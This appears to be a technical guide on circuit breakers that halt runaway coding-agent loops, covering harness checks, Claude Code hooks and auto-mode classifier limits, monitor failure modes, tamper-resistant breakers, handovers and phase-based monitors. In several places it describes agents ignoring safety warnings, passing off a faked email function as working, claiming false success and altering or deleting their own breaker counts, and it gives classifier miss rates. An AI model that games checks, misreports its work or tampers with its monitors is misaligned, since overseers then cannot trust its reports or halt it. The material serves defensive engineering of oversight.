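| Instruction in the prompt or a project file | Whatever is in the model's context | Nothing by force, since the model has to comply | Any limits outside the model |
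| Check inside the harness | Tool calls, results and token counts in the session | The next tool call or model call | Limits in the outer loop, separate processes and providers |
| Hook or separate process | What the harness passes on, plus files and processes on the machine | One call or the whole session | The harness's own limits and those of providers |
| Limit held by a provider | Requests, spending and use of credentials | Further model calls or actions on that provider's service | Limits at other providers |

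Suppose the developer adds a line to the password-reset agent's project file telling it to stop and report if the email test fails three times with the same error. An instruction like this can also cover conditions that are hard to measure, such as needing a service that the machine doesn't have. But the model has to keep the count itself, and the count restarts at zero in each new session of a Ralph loop. The instruction isn't a circuit breaker, because nothing outside the model enforces it.

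A check inside the harness doesn't rely on the model to stop itself. Most of the turn limits and repetition detectors described earlier work this way. But such a check can't stop an outer loop from starting another session, and it may never run if the harness hangs during a tool call. A separate process can monitor the harness and kill it.

A provider's limit still works when every program on the user's machine has failed. A cap on automatic top-ups would have ended Albergotti's loop while he was away. But a cap on a shared account can halt a colleague's agent too. Cutting off the model also doesn't stop anything the agent has already started, such as a rented server.

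### Warnings and halts

An agent can receive a clear warning and carry on. In *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight*, Yuhang Wang (2026) calls this the enforcement gap and measures the effect of making warnings binding. Most of the experiments used Reflexion-style agents, in which a model drafts a plan, criticises it and revises it. Wang inserted a harmful step into the plan and put it back after each revision. In one condition, the program logged the model's safety warnings and continued, while in the other it aborted the run after any warning. Both conditions used the same reviewing model and the same harmful steps.

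The table shows the share of runs in which the harmful step achieved its goal.

| Test | Warning only | Warning aborts the run |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed set of commercial and open-weight models | 48.3% | 10.8% |
| Five commercial models, 200 tasks | 58.0% | 5.3% |
| Loop imitating LangChain | 83% | 31% |
| Loop imitating AutoGen | 74% | 24% |

The program wrongly aborted four of 250 runs with harmless plans, each time because the plan contained cautious wording such as "verify user permission before proceeding".

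Wang explains the gap with two probabilities. If the review flags a harmful step with probability p_d, and the program halts on a flag with probability p_e, then a single review lets through at least

1 − p_d × p_e

of the harmful steps. When p_e is zero, a better reviewer makes no difference. Wang estimates p_d at about 0.71, so the formula predicts that at least 100% of attacks succeed without enforcement and at least 29% with it. The measured 48.3% and 10.8% are both below these minimums, although Wang presents them as confirmation. Wang attributes the first discrepancy to agents that halted by themselves. But one type of attack succeeded in only 4.2% of runs even without enforcement, so many attacks probably failed for other reasons. The second discrepancy may come from repeated reviews, since two independent reviews at 71% would miss only about 8%. The formula fits poorly, but the comparison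 between the two conditions doesn't depend on it.

A program can enforce a warning only if it can recognise it. On the 200 tasks, 31.7% of attacks on Grok-4.3 still succeeded with enforcement on, because its reviews often contained no recognisable verdict. Wang trained a small model to interpret unclear verdicts. In a test with artificial examples, attack success was 15.0% with keyword rules, 2.63% with the small model before training, and 0.71% after training. However, for one type of unclear verdict, the trained model halted every harmless run. Requiring the reviewer to fill in a fixed yes-or-no field would avoid much of the ambiguity.

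Wang inspected the code of LangChain 0.2.16 and AutoGen 0.2.38. Both had iteration caps and other stopping conditions, but neither stopped on a reviewer's safety warning unless the developer wrote a condition for it. Both versions are old, and the figures in the table come from loops Wang wrote to imitate them, so these results are weak evidence about current releases. Claude Code can refuse an action on the verdict of a script or a second model, so the claim that no deployed framework enforces such warnings is too broad.

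The simulated world in the paper has even less bearing on coding agents. Wang uses Emergence World, a simulation in which unsupervised agents committed crimes, starved or enforced conformity, only as an opening analogy and ran no experiments in it. The experiments covered tasks such as email, personal finance and system administration. An appendix counts eight of the 50 original tasks as coding, while the main text lists no coding category. The experiments also tested deliberate attacks, and most runaway loops involve no attacker. The percentages therefore don't apply to a stuck coding agent. The need to connect a detector to something that can halt the run still applies, and OpenDev does this by pausing an agent that has ignored a warning about repetition.

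### Hooks that stop an agent and hooks that keep it going

Claude Code lets users make this connection with hooks, which are scripts, web requests or model prompts that run automatically at fixed points in a session. According to Anthropic, a PreToolUse hook runs before a tool call, receives the tool's name and input, and can deny the call. If it does, the model receives the reason. The same hooks run inside subagents, so they still apply when the agent delegates work. Crosley's *Claude Code Hooks Explained* adds that a denial holds even in the mode that skips permission prompts, and that a hook can tighten the permission rules but not loosen them.

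An agent can keep running after a hook denies a tool call. If the hook refuses the fourth identical email test, for example, the agent may edit another file and try something else. To halt the agent, the hook returns `continue: false`. The PostToolBatch hook, which runs after each group of tool calls, is a good place for a repetition breaker. It receives the calls and their results, and it can end the loop before Claude Code makes another model call.

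A Stop hook runs when the agent has finished responding and can send it back to work. This helps against false success, because the hook can run the test suite itself and reject the agent's claim to be done. But if the tests can't pass, for example because the mail server is missing, the hook creates a loop. Anthropic warned in July 2025 that such a hook could keep Claude Code "running indefinitely".

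Claude Code now ends the turn after Stop hooks have continued it eight times in a row. The count resets whenever the agent calls a tool, so an agent that reruns the email test after every rejection never reaches eight. This is another failure of bound coverage, since the limit applies only to an agent that keeps replying without calling a tool. A safer Stop hook would keep its own count of rejections and let the agent stop after the third, with the task marked as unfinished.

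A hook can even loop without involving the model. A FileChanged hook runs whenever a watched file changes, including when the hook itself changes it. Anthropic gives the example of a script that corrects the line endings in a data file. The script must first check whether there is anything to correct, because rewriting the file triggers the hook again even if the contents stay the same. A limit on turns or tokens wouldn't catch this loop, because the loop uses neither.

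### When refusals pile up

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a classifier, a second model that approves or blocks actions before they run. File reads and edits inside the project skip this review, but shell commands generally go through it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

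After a single refusal, the agent receives the reason and may look for a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code stops the model and hands control to a person. If it is running without a user interface, it ends the process instead. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the same two counts. According to a third-party summary by Arantic, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive refusals but not the total, so an agent whose refusals are spread out can still reach the limit of 20.

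The thresholds allow for many false alarms. In 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. At that rate, an agent would reach 20 false refusals after about 5,000 calls on average. Three false refusals in a row would be extremely unlikely if the errors were independent, but an agent that retries nearly the same action will probably be refused again.

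The classifier also let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions in which an agent exceeded what the user had authorised. It checks whether actions are safe, not whether the agent is making progress, so the refusal limit would never stop an agent that keeps rerunning the email test. If an outer loop restarts a session that reached the limit, the new session presumably begins with both counts at zero.

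Returning control to a person helps only if that person looks carefully. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. In its study of 1,053 paid testers, a research vendor replaced one prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic has an interest in this result, and the testers weren't working on their own code. An alert after three refusals is much rarer than an ordinary prompt, so it may get more attention. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval, which suggests that they examine some requests closely.

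### When the breaker itself fails

When a monitor crashes, times out or loses its connection, it fails open if the agent keeps working and fails closed if the agent stops. These security terms mean the opposite of the electrical ones, so a monitor that fails open leaves the circuit breaker closed.

Most Claude Code hooks fail open by default. Anthropic says that if a PreToolUse hook crashes, exceeds its time limit or has a mistyped path, the tool call usually continues to the normal permission checks. A script that runs correctly can also fail to block a call if it exits with code 1, the conventional Unix code for failure, because Claude Code treats only code 2 as a block. Setting `onFailure` to "block" makes a script or web hook fail closed. Anthropic suggests testing this by leaving out the script and checking that Claude Code refuses the call.

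The setting has no effect on Stop hooks. If a failed Stop hook blocked the agent from finishing, the agent would go back to work, but it can't repair the hook. The agent is therefore allowed to finish, which is the right outcome for preventing runaway loops but lets it claim success without verification.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's auto mode denies an action if the company's servers review the session's actions but return no verdict for that one. If the servers don't review the session at all, Claude Code sends the actions to a classifier through its own requests. Wang's controller is less strict and treats an unrecognised verdict as permission to continue.

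Whether a monitor should fail open (let agents continue) or fail closed (stop them) depends on what the agents could do while it is down. Suppose a repetition detector fails for an hour while 20 agents work on separate branches, each with $5 left under a hard limit. Failing open can waste at most about $100, plus any calls that overshoot the limit, while failing closed idles all 20 agents. If one of them is about to alter a customer database, a short delay does much less harm than a mistake, so the monitor for that step should fail closed. As a compromise for lower-risk work, the harness can allow a fixed number of turns without the monitor, perhaps ten, and then halt the agent.

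A breaker that runs as a separate process should also send a regular signal that it is working. Otherwise, a crashed breaker looks the same as a healthy one with nothing to report.

### Keeping the breaker out of the agent's reach

A coding agent often runs commands with the same access rights as its user. If the breaker stores its failure count or threshold in the project folder, the agent can change them, even without intending harm. The password-reset agent might delete the count while cleaning up temporary files, or raise the three-failure limit because it seems to be causing the error.

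Wang cites the reference monitor, a standard that James Anderson introduced in a 1972 study of computer security. Every access must pass through the monitor, nobody can tamper with it, and its designers can show that it works correctly. For a coding agent, this means keeping the breaker's program, thresholds and counts where the agent cannot change them, preferably under a different user account. The agent may still read them to report how many attempts remain.

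Claude Code applies some of these principles. An administrator can install hooks through managed settings, and user or project settings can't disable them. A ConfigChange hook can keep edits to other settings files from taking effect in the running session. A project's settings files can't turn on auto mode or the mode that skips permission prompts. The classifier's default rules also block an agent from modifying its own permission settings, but only if the classifier recognises the attempt.

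A provider's spending limit is easier to protect because the provider tracks spending on its own computers. The agent's credentials should let it spend from the account but not change the limit.

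## Stopping, handing over and restarting

After a run ends, the outer loop or the developer must decide what to do next. A finished password-reset feature can go to review, while a run halted by a breaker may need a mail server, a different plan or more money. The harness therefore has to record how the run ended.

### Naming the ending

Macedo (2026), in *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent*, proposes that every loop should end in a named terminal state. The paper lists five, shown here with examples from the password-reset task:

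| Terminal state | Example |
|---|---|
| Success | The feature passes its checks |
| No-op | The application already has a reset page |
| Blocked | The tests need a mail server that the agent can't provide |
| Stalled | Several rounds have brought no progress |
| Exhausted | The budget ran out while tests were still failing |

Macedo adds that an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success. But Claude Code sometimes exits with code 0, the conventional sign of success, while its JSON output marks the result as an error, for instance because a login token has expired. Ralph for Claude Code checks for this mismatch before it saves the session, because otherwise it could keep retrying with a session that can't work.

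Anthropic's Agent SDK also distinguishes five endings: success, the turn limit, the budget limit, an error during the run, and repeated failure to produce output in the required format. Only a success includes the agent's final text. But "success" means only that the model finished normally. If the password-reset agent reports the missing mail server and stops, as it should, the SDK records a success even though the run was blocked. An outer loop needs a separate check to tell a blocked run from a completed task.

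Macedo ranks such checks on a five-level ladder:

1. A deterministic check, such as an exit code or an exact expected output
2. A rule applied to the text, such as a linter or a schema
3. Delayed evidence from the field, such as a deployment or a customer's response
4. A model's judgement against a rubric
5. A person's approval

Levels 1 and 2 can run unattended. Macedo mainly warns against treating a model's opinion as a deterministic check. If a model has to judge the work, it should be a different model from the one that did it.

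Macedo classified all 50 loops in the Loop Library, a public catalogue. The main check was at level 1 or 2 in 70% of the loops and was a model's judgement in 22%. Most loops (74%) had named terminal states, but a person had to start 78% of them, so most weren't fully automatic.

These figures describe designs, and Macedo did not measure outcomes. A specification can include a "stalled" state without any way to detect a stall. The classification was also one researcher's reading of one catalogue, and the levels overlap. Macedo lists tests under level 3, but a test suite that returns an exit code also fits level 1, so the 70% depends partly on how Macedo classified such loops. For a future study, Macedo suggests measuring the cost per accepted change. If a loop costs $60 to run and produces 12 changes that pass verification, the cost is $5 per accepted change, regardless of how many runs were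 reported as successful.

### Checking that the work is complete

Early versions of Ralph for Claude Code could stop in the middle of a project, because they took phrases such as "implementation complete" as signs that the agent had finished. An agent may write those words in a changelog after the first of ten features. Version 0.9.9 added a second condition, an explicit exit signal that the agent sets to true or false in a status block. The loop now exits only if it has counted at least two completion indicators and the signal is true:

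| Completion indicators | Exit signal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two or more | True | Exit |
| Two or more | False | Continue |
| Two or more | Missing | Continue |
| Fewer than two | True | Continue |

An agent that writes "Phase complete, moving to next feature" can therefore set the signal to false and carry on. The loop also continues if the status block is missing, so an agent that never writes one has to be stopped another way.

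More premature exits followed. Version 0.10.1 forced an exit after five completion indicators in a row, and version 0.11.1 fixed a bug that ended some runs after exactly five sessions. Since that fix, an indicator counts only if the exit signal is true. In the default JSON mode, the program now ignores suggestive phrases. The two conditions are therefore almost the same, and the agent mostly has to declare twice that it is finished. This prevents exits caused by a stray phrase, but an agent that mistakes its fake email function for a working one will still declare success twice.

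The loop also skips the check and ends if the agent gives two "done" signals in a row, if every item on the to-do list is ticked, or after three sessions devoted to testing. The last rule is based on the assumption that an agent with nothing left to do but test has completed the feature. But an agent that spends three sessions rerunning the email test might also trigger this rule, and the loop would then report a stalled run as finished.

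A completion check can also be too strict. Ralph for Claude Code used to require every item on the list to be completed, but the agent treated low-priority items as optional and skipped them, so neither ended the run. Users can now put such items under a heading like "Nice to Have", which the check ignores. A loop may also lack a completion condition. *Ralph Loop has no completion condition*, a ticket on Drupal's code-hosting site, describes a loop that someone had to cancel by hand. It proposes a default cap of three iterations and explicit criteria, such as a passing visual check for every page.

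### What to do when the breaker trips

A breaker that just kills the agent's process can leave a file half written or lose an hour of work. A better shutdown deals with the current call, saves the work, records the reason for stopping, reports what the agent tried, and only then releases the machine's resources.

Whether to finish or cancel the current call depends on what the call does. Stopping a file search is harmless, but a database migration should normally run to completion or roll back. A hung call may never finish, so the wait needs a time limit. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start*, a guide to an agent framework, gives an example that waits up to five seconds for a safe point, then immediately cancels the agent and any nested subagents. Cancelling only the main agent could leave its subagents running and spending money. In Agno's *Cancel While Member Runs*, cancelling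 a team of agents also cancels the member at work, and the framework saves both runs as cancelled.

Cancelling a request to an outside service doesn't show whether the service has already acted on it. If the breaker trips while the agent is sending an email, the harness should record the result as unknown. Recording it as failed could lead the next session to send the email again.

The harness can save the work by committing the current changes to a separate branch and labelling them unfinished. Ralph for Claude Code also has an option, off by default, to create a backup branch before each session so that a user can return to an earlier version. If the agent runs in an E2B cloud sandbox, the program copies changed files back to the user's machine after each session. A breaker that destroyed the sandbox before the copy would lose that session's edits.

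The record of a trip should include the rule that triggered it and the relevant numbers. ralph-starter reports the number of consecutive failures, total failures and different errors. Five failures with the same error suggest a single obstacle, while five different errors may mean that the agent is breaking new things. The harness should also keep its own running total of costs, because Anthropic warns that the cost fields may read zero after a session crashes. Qoder recommends logging both a failed result and a later process error but notifying the user only once, because both can describe the same failure.

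Releasing resources comes last because the earlier steps may need the files and processes. It includes stopping test servers, removing containers and temporary credentials, and freeing any locks the agent holds. Successful runs need this step too. In *Claude Code won't exit?*, the developer phpdeveloperstv describes a Ralph loop in which the agent had finished its work but its process never exited. The script was waiting for that exit before starting the next session, so the loop stalled until the developer killed the process.

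### Handing over to a person

A person who takes over shouldn't have to read a transcript of 50 turns. Here is a handover that the harness could write for the password-reset run:

```
Task      add password reset, as described in reset.md
State     blocked
Trip      email test failed 4 times with the same error
Error     connection refused, port 25
Tried     timeout of 30 seconds, then 60 seconds
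Code      branch reset-unfinished; 11 of 12 tests pass
Outside   no emails sent; live database unchanged
Spent     $3.10 of $5.00
Needs     a mail server for tests, or approval to simulate one
Resume    saved session ID
```

The "Needs" line is the most useful because it gives the person something to do. Ralph for Claude Code does this well when Claude Code lacks permission to run a command. Ralph halts, records the denied commands, and shows the user which setting to change. With a message such as "maximum turns reached", the user has to work out the cause.

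Anthropic suggests that a summary of a long session should preserve the objective and acceptance criteria, the files the agent read or changed, test results and errors, and decisions with their reasons. A handover should also list any effects the agent had outside the code, since the next person can't find those by reading the branch.

The harness can fill in most of this from its own records, such as the error text, the test count and the spending. This is safer than asking the agent, which might report a test as passing because it replaced the email function. It also works after the budget runs out. If the team also wants the agent's view of the cause, it can reserve enough money for one last model call and mark the answer as the agent's opinion.

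The next agent session may need less information than a person does. Written summaries tended to mislead restarted sessions in the FailFast experiments, so the new session should probably get the error, the test results and the saved edits, but not the old agent's theory of the bug.

An agent running unattended sometimes hands over by asking a question, such as which email provider to use, when nobody is there to answer. Ralph for Claude Code then adds a corrective message to the next session and doesn't count the session containing the question toward its no-progress limit. This avoids a false trip if the question was unnecessary. But if the agent can't continue without an answer, it may ask again in every session, and the no-progress rule won't stop it. Ending the run as blocked after the second such question would use fewer sessions.

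### Cooldowns and trial runs

Some halted runs need only approval to continue. OpenAI separates failures, such as hitting a turn limit, from expected pauses, in which the agent waits for a person to approve an action. After a pause, the run should resume from its saved state rather than begin a new turn, so that the turn count and history stay consistent. OpenAI's *Results and state* explains that an interrupted run returns its state instead of a final answer, so a program shouldn't treat the missing answer as a failure.

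After a real trip, Ralph for Claude Code keeps its breaker open for 30 minutes by default and then moves it to half-open. If the next session makes progress, the breaker closes; otherwise it opens again. The program checks whether the 30 minutes have passed when it initialises the breaker, typically at its next start, so a person or a scheduler may have to restart it. A trip also resets the saved conversation, so the trial session isn't an exact repeat. It receives the remaining tasks, a summary of the previous session's work and the breaker's state.

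ralph-starter defines a 30-second cooldown followed by a single retry, but its loop normally exits as soon as the breaker trips. According to its documentation, the cooldown matters more for long-running or restarted loops. For critical code such as payments, the documentation recommends tripping on the first failure and having a person review the error before restarting. A restart from scratch clears the breaker's error history. An error that has already occurred five times could then occur several more times before the new loop trips.

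Repeated trials can turn into a slow runaway loop. If a scheduler restarts Ralph for Claude Code after every cooldown, and each trial session lasts 15 minutes, a hopeless task gets 32 trials a day. At $2 a session, that costs $64 a day, even though the breaker works as designed every time. The program also has an option, meant for fully unattended work, that closes the breaker at every start without waiting. This option makes the breaker almost useless if a scheduler restarts the program whenever it exits. A limit on the total number of trials, stored where restarts don't clear it, would stop both loops.

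The trial also needs a suitable pass criterion. Because any changed file can count as progress, the password-reset agent could pass by raising the timeout again. A better rule would close the breaker only after the condition that tripped it has gone, which here means that the email test no longer returns the same error.

### Why waiting rarely helps a stuck agent

A 30-minute cooldown may be long enough for an overloaded service to recover, but a missing mail server will still be missing afterwards.

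Retrying without a change isn't always pointless, since a model can take a different path from the same prompt. But each failure is evidence that the task is beyond the agent as things stand. Suppose the agent can solve half of all tasks, and each attempt at a solvable task succeeds half the time. After k failed attempts, the probability that the task is solvable is

1 / (1 + 2ᵏ)

The chance that the next attempt succeeds is half of that, so it starts at 25%, falls to about 17% after one failure, and is below 6% after three. One unchanged retry may be worthwhile, but a fourth attempt probably isn't.

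Something should therefore change before a stuck agent tries again, and the terminal state suggests what. A blocked run needs whatever is missing, such as a mail server, a permission or an answer. A stalled run may do better with a fresh context, a smaller task, a stronger model or advice from someone who knows the code.

An exhausted run is harder to classify because the agent may have been close to finishing. Qoder recommends looking for loops and blocked tools before raising a turn limit. If the number of passing tests was still rising, it makes sense to allow more turns, and the harness can resume the saved session with its full context. If the number hadn't risen for 40 turns, the run had stalled before reaching its limit, and a higher limit would mostly prolong the stall.

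Waiting helps when the obstacle is outside the task and likely to clear by itself. When an account reaches Anthropic's five-hour usage limit, Ralph for Claude Code offers to wait 60 minutes or exit, and it waits if nobody answers within 30 seconds. *Circuit Breaker Pattern*, VirtualAgentics' documentation for a tool that parses code-review comments, describes using retries for rate limits and timeouts, and a breaker for persistent failures such as provider outages. In its sample settings, the breaker opens after five failures and stays open for 60 seconds.

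Some errors from the model provider don't clear with time. An expired login has to be renewed, and some errors come from the saved session, so the harness has to start a new one. The harness should also count outages separately from the failures it uses to detect stuck agents. Otherwise, three sessions that fail because the model is unavailable could be counted as three sessions without a changed file, and an agent that wasn't stuck would need human intervention.

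### One failed item in a queue

Many outer loops work through a queue of tasks, so when a breaker trips on one task, the designer has to decide whether the loop should continue with the others. *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?* (Brooker, 2022) describes the same problem in services, using the example of a database split into three parts by the first letter of the key (A–H, I–R and S–Z). An event called AaronCon overloads the first part, while the other two work normally. If the breaker treats the whole database as down, it cuts off Jane and Tracy, whose keys are in the working parts. If it stays closed and lets every request through, it does nothing about the overload. To avoid both problems, the breaker would have to predict whether a particular request is likely to work, and it may not be able to tell that from the failures of other requests.

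Ralph for Claude Code has the same choice in its task queue. By default, when an item fails, Ralph marks it as failed and goes on to the next item in the queue, leaving any items that depend on the failed one pending. With `--halt-on-failure`, it stops the whole queue at the first failure.

Suppose the queue has 20 items, each costing about $2, and the password-reset task is third. If the task fails because its tests contradict each other, halting the queue leaves 17 unrelated items undone overnight. If it fails because the team's test server is down, skipping the task is worse than halting, because every later item will fail in the same way and the team will have spent another $34 by morning.

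A second breaker for the whole queue can help distinguish these cases. Each item keeps its own breaker, and the queue halts only after several items in a row have failed with the same normalised error. Matching the errors matters because unrelated failures can also occur in a row. If each item has an independent 20% chance of failing, a queue of 20 has about an 11% chance of containing three consecutive failures.

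In *Fixing retries with token buckets and circuit breakers* (2022), Brooker considers readers' suggestion that a breaker should block only retries, not first attempts. In the queue, every item would get one attempt, but failed items would not be retried while many items were failing. This protects unrelated tasks but is wasteful during a shared outage, because an agent's first attempt uses far more resources than a typical web request. Instead of relying on first attempts to detect the outage, the harness can run a quick check that the test server responds before starting the next item, and pause the queue if it doesn't.

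A paused item should also keep the right status. Slack's engineers gave Checkpoint, the company's system for coordinating automated tests and deployments, breakers that can defer requests as well as drop them. Deferring suits tasks that failed for external reasons. When Ralph for Claude Code resumes a queue, it picks up only pending items, so a task marked as failed during an outage stays undone after the server recovers. The harness should return such tasks to pending and reserve "failed" for tasks that need a change.

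## Breakers from planning to testing

Reading for twenty minutes without an edit is normal while an agent plans the password-reset feature, but suspicious once it should be building the reset page. A single threshold therefore rarely suits every phase. The Drupal ticket *Ralph Loop has no completion condition* proposes a cap of three iterations but leaves open whether it should apply to every loop or only to the phase that checks how pages look.

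The table gives suitable signals for the four phases before deployment.

| Phase | What counts as progress | What should trip the breaker | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | More tasks have a check that can fail | Repeated rewrites, growing scope, tasks with no check | A person settles the open question or cuts the plan |
| Implementation | Planned items start to work | Repeated failed edits, edits outside the plan, an oversized change | The harness halts, and a person approves or splits the work |
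| Review | Fewer serious findings remain open | A closed finding returns, or rounds pass with no change | A person decides the dispute |
| Testing | More of the original tests pass | The same failure persists, other tests break, or tests change | The harness restores the last good version and hands over |

An outer loop that starts a separate session for each phase can track the current phase directly. When one long session covers several phases, the harness has to infer the current phase from the agent's actions.

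### Turning a run into a graph of phases

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a way to do this in *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*. They analysed 4,000 runs in which two agent frameworks, SWE-agent and OpenHands, attempted the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified with each of four models.

The program turns each run into a graph. Each distinct action, identified by the tool and its arguments, is a node, and an arrow leads from each action to the next. When the agent repeats an action, the arrow leads back to an existing node and forms a loop. Other arrows link directories to their files and files to blocks of code, so the graph also shows whether the agent is focusing on one place or moving around the project.

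The program then labels the actions with three phases of bug fixing: localization (finding the code to change), patching and validation. Some labels depend on what came before. A test run counts as localization before the first patch, because it helps to find the bug, and as validation afterwards. Here is how the start of a password-reset run might look:

```
1   read login.ts            localization
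2   search for "sendMail"    localization
3   edit reset.ts            patching
4   run email test           validation
5   edit mailer.ts           patching
6   run email test           validation
```

The program shortens this to L₂PVPV, where the 2 means two localization steps in a row. Step 6 leads back to the node from step 4, so the graph contains a loop.

SWE-agent's instructions tell the model to localize, patch and validate, in that order. The model may return to an earlier phase, but it violates the plan if it patches before localizing or submits a patch without validating it.

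Solved runs almost always ended in validation, while unsolved runs often ended in localization or patching. Loops alone are weak evidence of failure. Claude Sonnet 4 solved more tasks than weaker models but showed more of the inefficient patterns, and its graph size and loop counts mostly didn't distinguish solved runs from unsolved ones.

### Correcting the agent during the run

Liu and colleagues also built a monitor that updates the graph after each step of a SWE-agent run and applies three rules:

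- If the agent violates the plan, for example by submitting an untested patch, the monitor drops that step and tells the agent which phase it skipped.
- If the agent repeats a cycle of actions without progress, the monitor drops the latest step. It tells the agent to summarise the failure and choose one decisive next step.
- If the agent stays in one phase too long, for example by navigating for at least five steps without an edit, the monitor keeps the step and adds a message. The message begins "You may be stuck in localization" (or whichever phase applies) and suggests what to do, such as running a test that reproduces the bug.

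The last rule keeps the step because no single action caused the problem, and the agent may still need what it has read. Dropping a step is stronger than a warning because it blocks the untested patch. But the monitor never ends a run, so SWE-agent still relied on its limit of $2 per task.

For the trial, the researchers started from 153 runs with problems. They repeated the task from each run three times without the monitor and kept the 86 tasks on which the problem came back at least twice. Then they ran those tasks with the monitor on.

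| Model | Tasks | Solved | Average steps | Runs with oscillation | Runs that violated the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17 | 11.8% → 35.3% | 38.1 → 26.6 | 100% → 5.9% | 52.9% → 17.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | 8.7% → 21.7% | 41.4 → 28.3 | 100% → 0% | 73.9% → 17.4% |
| Devstral-small | 46 | 10.9% → 17.8% | 99.5 → 39.6 | 100% → 8.9% | 37.0% → 8.9% |

Oscillation fell by more than 90% for every model. The total number of solved tasks rose from 9 to 19, with each model solving only three or four more. Claude Sonnet 4 wasn't in the trial.

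The real gains are probably smaller, because a task without the monitor counted as solved only if every run that reproduced the problem solved it, while each monitored task apparently had just one run. Suppose the agent solves a task in 40% of its runs and the monitor has no effect. If two runs without the monitor must both succeed, the task counts as solved 16% of the time, compared with 40% for a single monitored run, so the monitor appears to add 24 percentage points.

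The comparison of oscillation is also biased in the monitor's favour. The researchers selected the unmonitored runs for their problems, so all of them oscillated, but a fresh run might not have oscillated even without the monitor. The monitor also removes the dropped step from the graph, which can erase a loop from the record. Liu and colleagues report that 94.1% of the monitored runs were free of problems, but this figure seems to cover only oscillation, because about 11 runs still violated the plan.

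Monitoring adds almost no cost because it takes less than 10 milliseconds and uses no model calls. Liu and colleagues report the savings in steps, not money, but cost falls by a larger percentage than the number of steps because the context grows with each turn. In the earlier cost example, cutting a run from 100 turns to 40 reduces its input from 11.9 million tokens to 2.4 million. If the reported step counts exclude dropped steps, the actual saving is smaller, because the model had already generated those steps.

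Plan violations fell by 67–76%, less than oscillation did. Liu and colleagues suspect that a message about a loop is easier to follow because almost any new action breaks the loop. An agent that believes its patch is finished has to act against that belief to follow a message about skipped validation, and it may submit the patch anyway. Sometimes the agent is right, as when DeepSeek-V3 fixed an issue in the web framework Django with six localization steps, a single edit and no test. A harness can run the tests itself whenever the agent submits a patch, so that validation doesn't depend on the agent following the message.

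The five-step rule would need adjusting for other agents. On tasks of medium difficulty, a common pattern in OpenHands' successful runs with Devstral started with at least ten localization steps. A monitor with SWE-agent's threshold would have interrupted every run that followed this pattern, though only by sending a message.

### Planning

In *Self-Improving Coding Agents*, Osmani (2026) recommends tasks that fit in one session and have clear pass or fail criteria. He would replace "Build the entire dashboard" with a task such as adding a navigation bar with three named links, where the link to the current page must be blue. In the password-reset plan, "make the reset secure" has no clear test for completion, so it needs a criterion such as "a link fails when someone uses it a second time." Progress in planning is therefore the number of tasks with such a check and the number of open questions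 that the agent or a person has settled, and the plan's length is a poor measure of it.

An agent has good reason to rewrite its plan when it learns something new, for example that the application can't send email. But if it switches from one email provider to another and back without reading another file or receiving an answer, it has no basis for choosing, and more drafts won't give it one. The harness can save each version of the plan with a list of what the agent read since the previous version, and trip the breaker on the third version based on no new information. It should then ask a person which provider to use. Stopping at this point wastes little work, since the agent hasn't changed any code.

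Growing scope needs a different response. Suppose a developer asks only for a password reset, and the plan grows from six tasks in the first draft to 15 in the fourth, including account recovery by text message and a new sign-up page. Each addition may be sensible, but the developer didn't ask for it. If the number of tasks doubles, the harness can halt planning and have the agent move everything the request doesn't require to a separate list for the developer.

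The Apache project's *spec-loop* runs one round of consolidation when a plan reaches 500 lines, before it starts building. Limiting this to one round is wise because an agent could otherwise keep rewriting a long plan forever. But line count is a crude measure of scope, since a large requirement such as "support all login methods" takes only one line.

A breaker can also act before planning starts. When Ralph for Claude Code imports a task from GitHub, it scores the description from 0 to 100 for signs of readiness, such as acceptance criteria, a checklist, code examples and sufficient length. If the score is below 60, Claude Code first writes an implementation plan. Another setting makes the import fail instead, so work can't begin on a vague request. But the score only measures the form of the text, and a long description with a neat checklist can still assume a mail server that doesn't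 exist. In an attended import, a person sees the generated plan before Ralph uses it. An unattended import approves the plan automatically, so it is safer to let the import fail when nobody is there to review it.

The format of a plan can cause extra iterations. ralphex, a tool that carries out written plans with Claude Code or Codex, finds unfinished work by looking for empty checkboxes. These should be under task headings. According to its documentation, checkboxes elsewhere, such as in a list of success criteria, cause extra iterations. Checking the file before the first session would catch misplaced checkboxes without a model call.

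### Implementation

During implementation, an agent makes progress when planned items start to work, such as when the request page loads, the code compiles, or the migration creates its table in a test database. The number of edits is a poor measure of progress. In one of Liu and colleagues' runs, SWE-agent with Devstral tried to replace text in a file called utils.py 183 times. Every attempt failed, and the run ended only when it reached its cost limit.

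A breaker that counts failed edits to the same file would have stopped this run early, even if the agent had changed the wording each time. Liu and colleagues found three common reasons for such failures, and each suggests its own correction:

| Why the edit fails | What the harness can do |
|---|---|
| The file doesn't contain the text to replace | Show the agent the current passage |
| The text occurs in several places | Ask for more of the surrounding lines |
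| The old and new text are identical | Ask whether the file needs a change at all |

The harness could send the matching correction after three failures in a row and halt the run after six. It should allow more successful edits before stepping in, because building the reset page may take a dozen changes to one file. Those edits become a warning sign when the agent keeps undoing them. Liu and colleagues found that agents reversed their own successful edits more often in unsolved runs.

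Osmani suggests aborting the loop if the agent touches critical files outside the task. To enforce this, the harness needs a list of the files the plan covers. Suppose the agent building the password reset tries to edit session.ts, which controls every login and isn't on the list. The edit may be justified, because a password reset should probably log out anyone who was using the old password. But a mistake in that file could lock out every customer, so the harness should block the edit until a person has seen the agent's reason and either added the file to the plan or refused.

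Halting on every file the plan doesn't list would cause many false trips, because the agent writes the plan before it has read all the code. For an ordinary helper file, recording the departure for the reviewer is enough. But ten unlisted files in a row suggest drift, even if none of them is critical.

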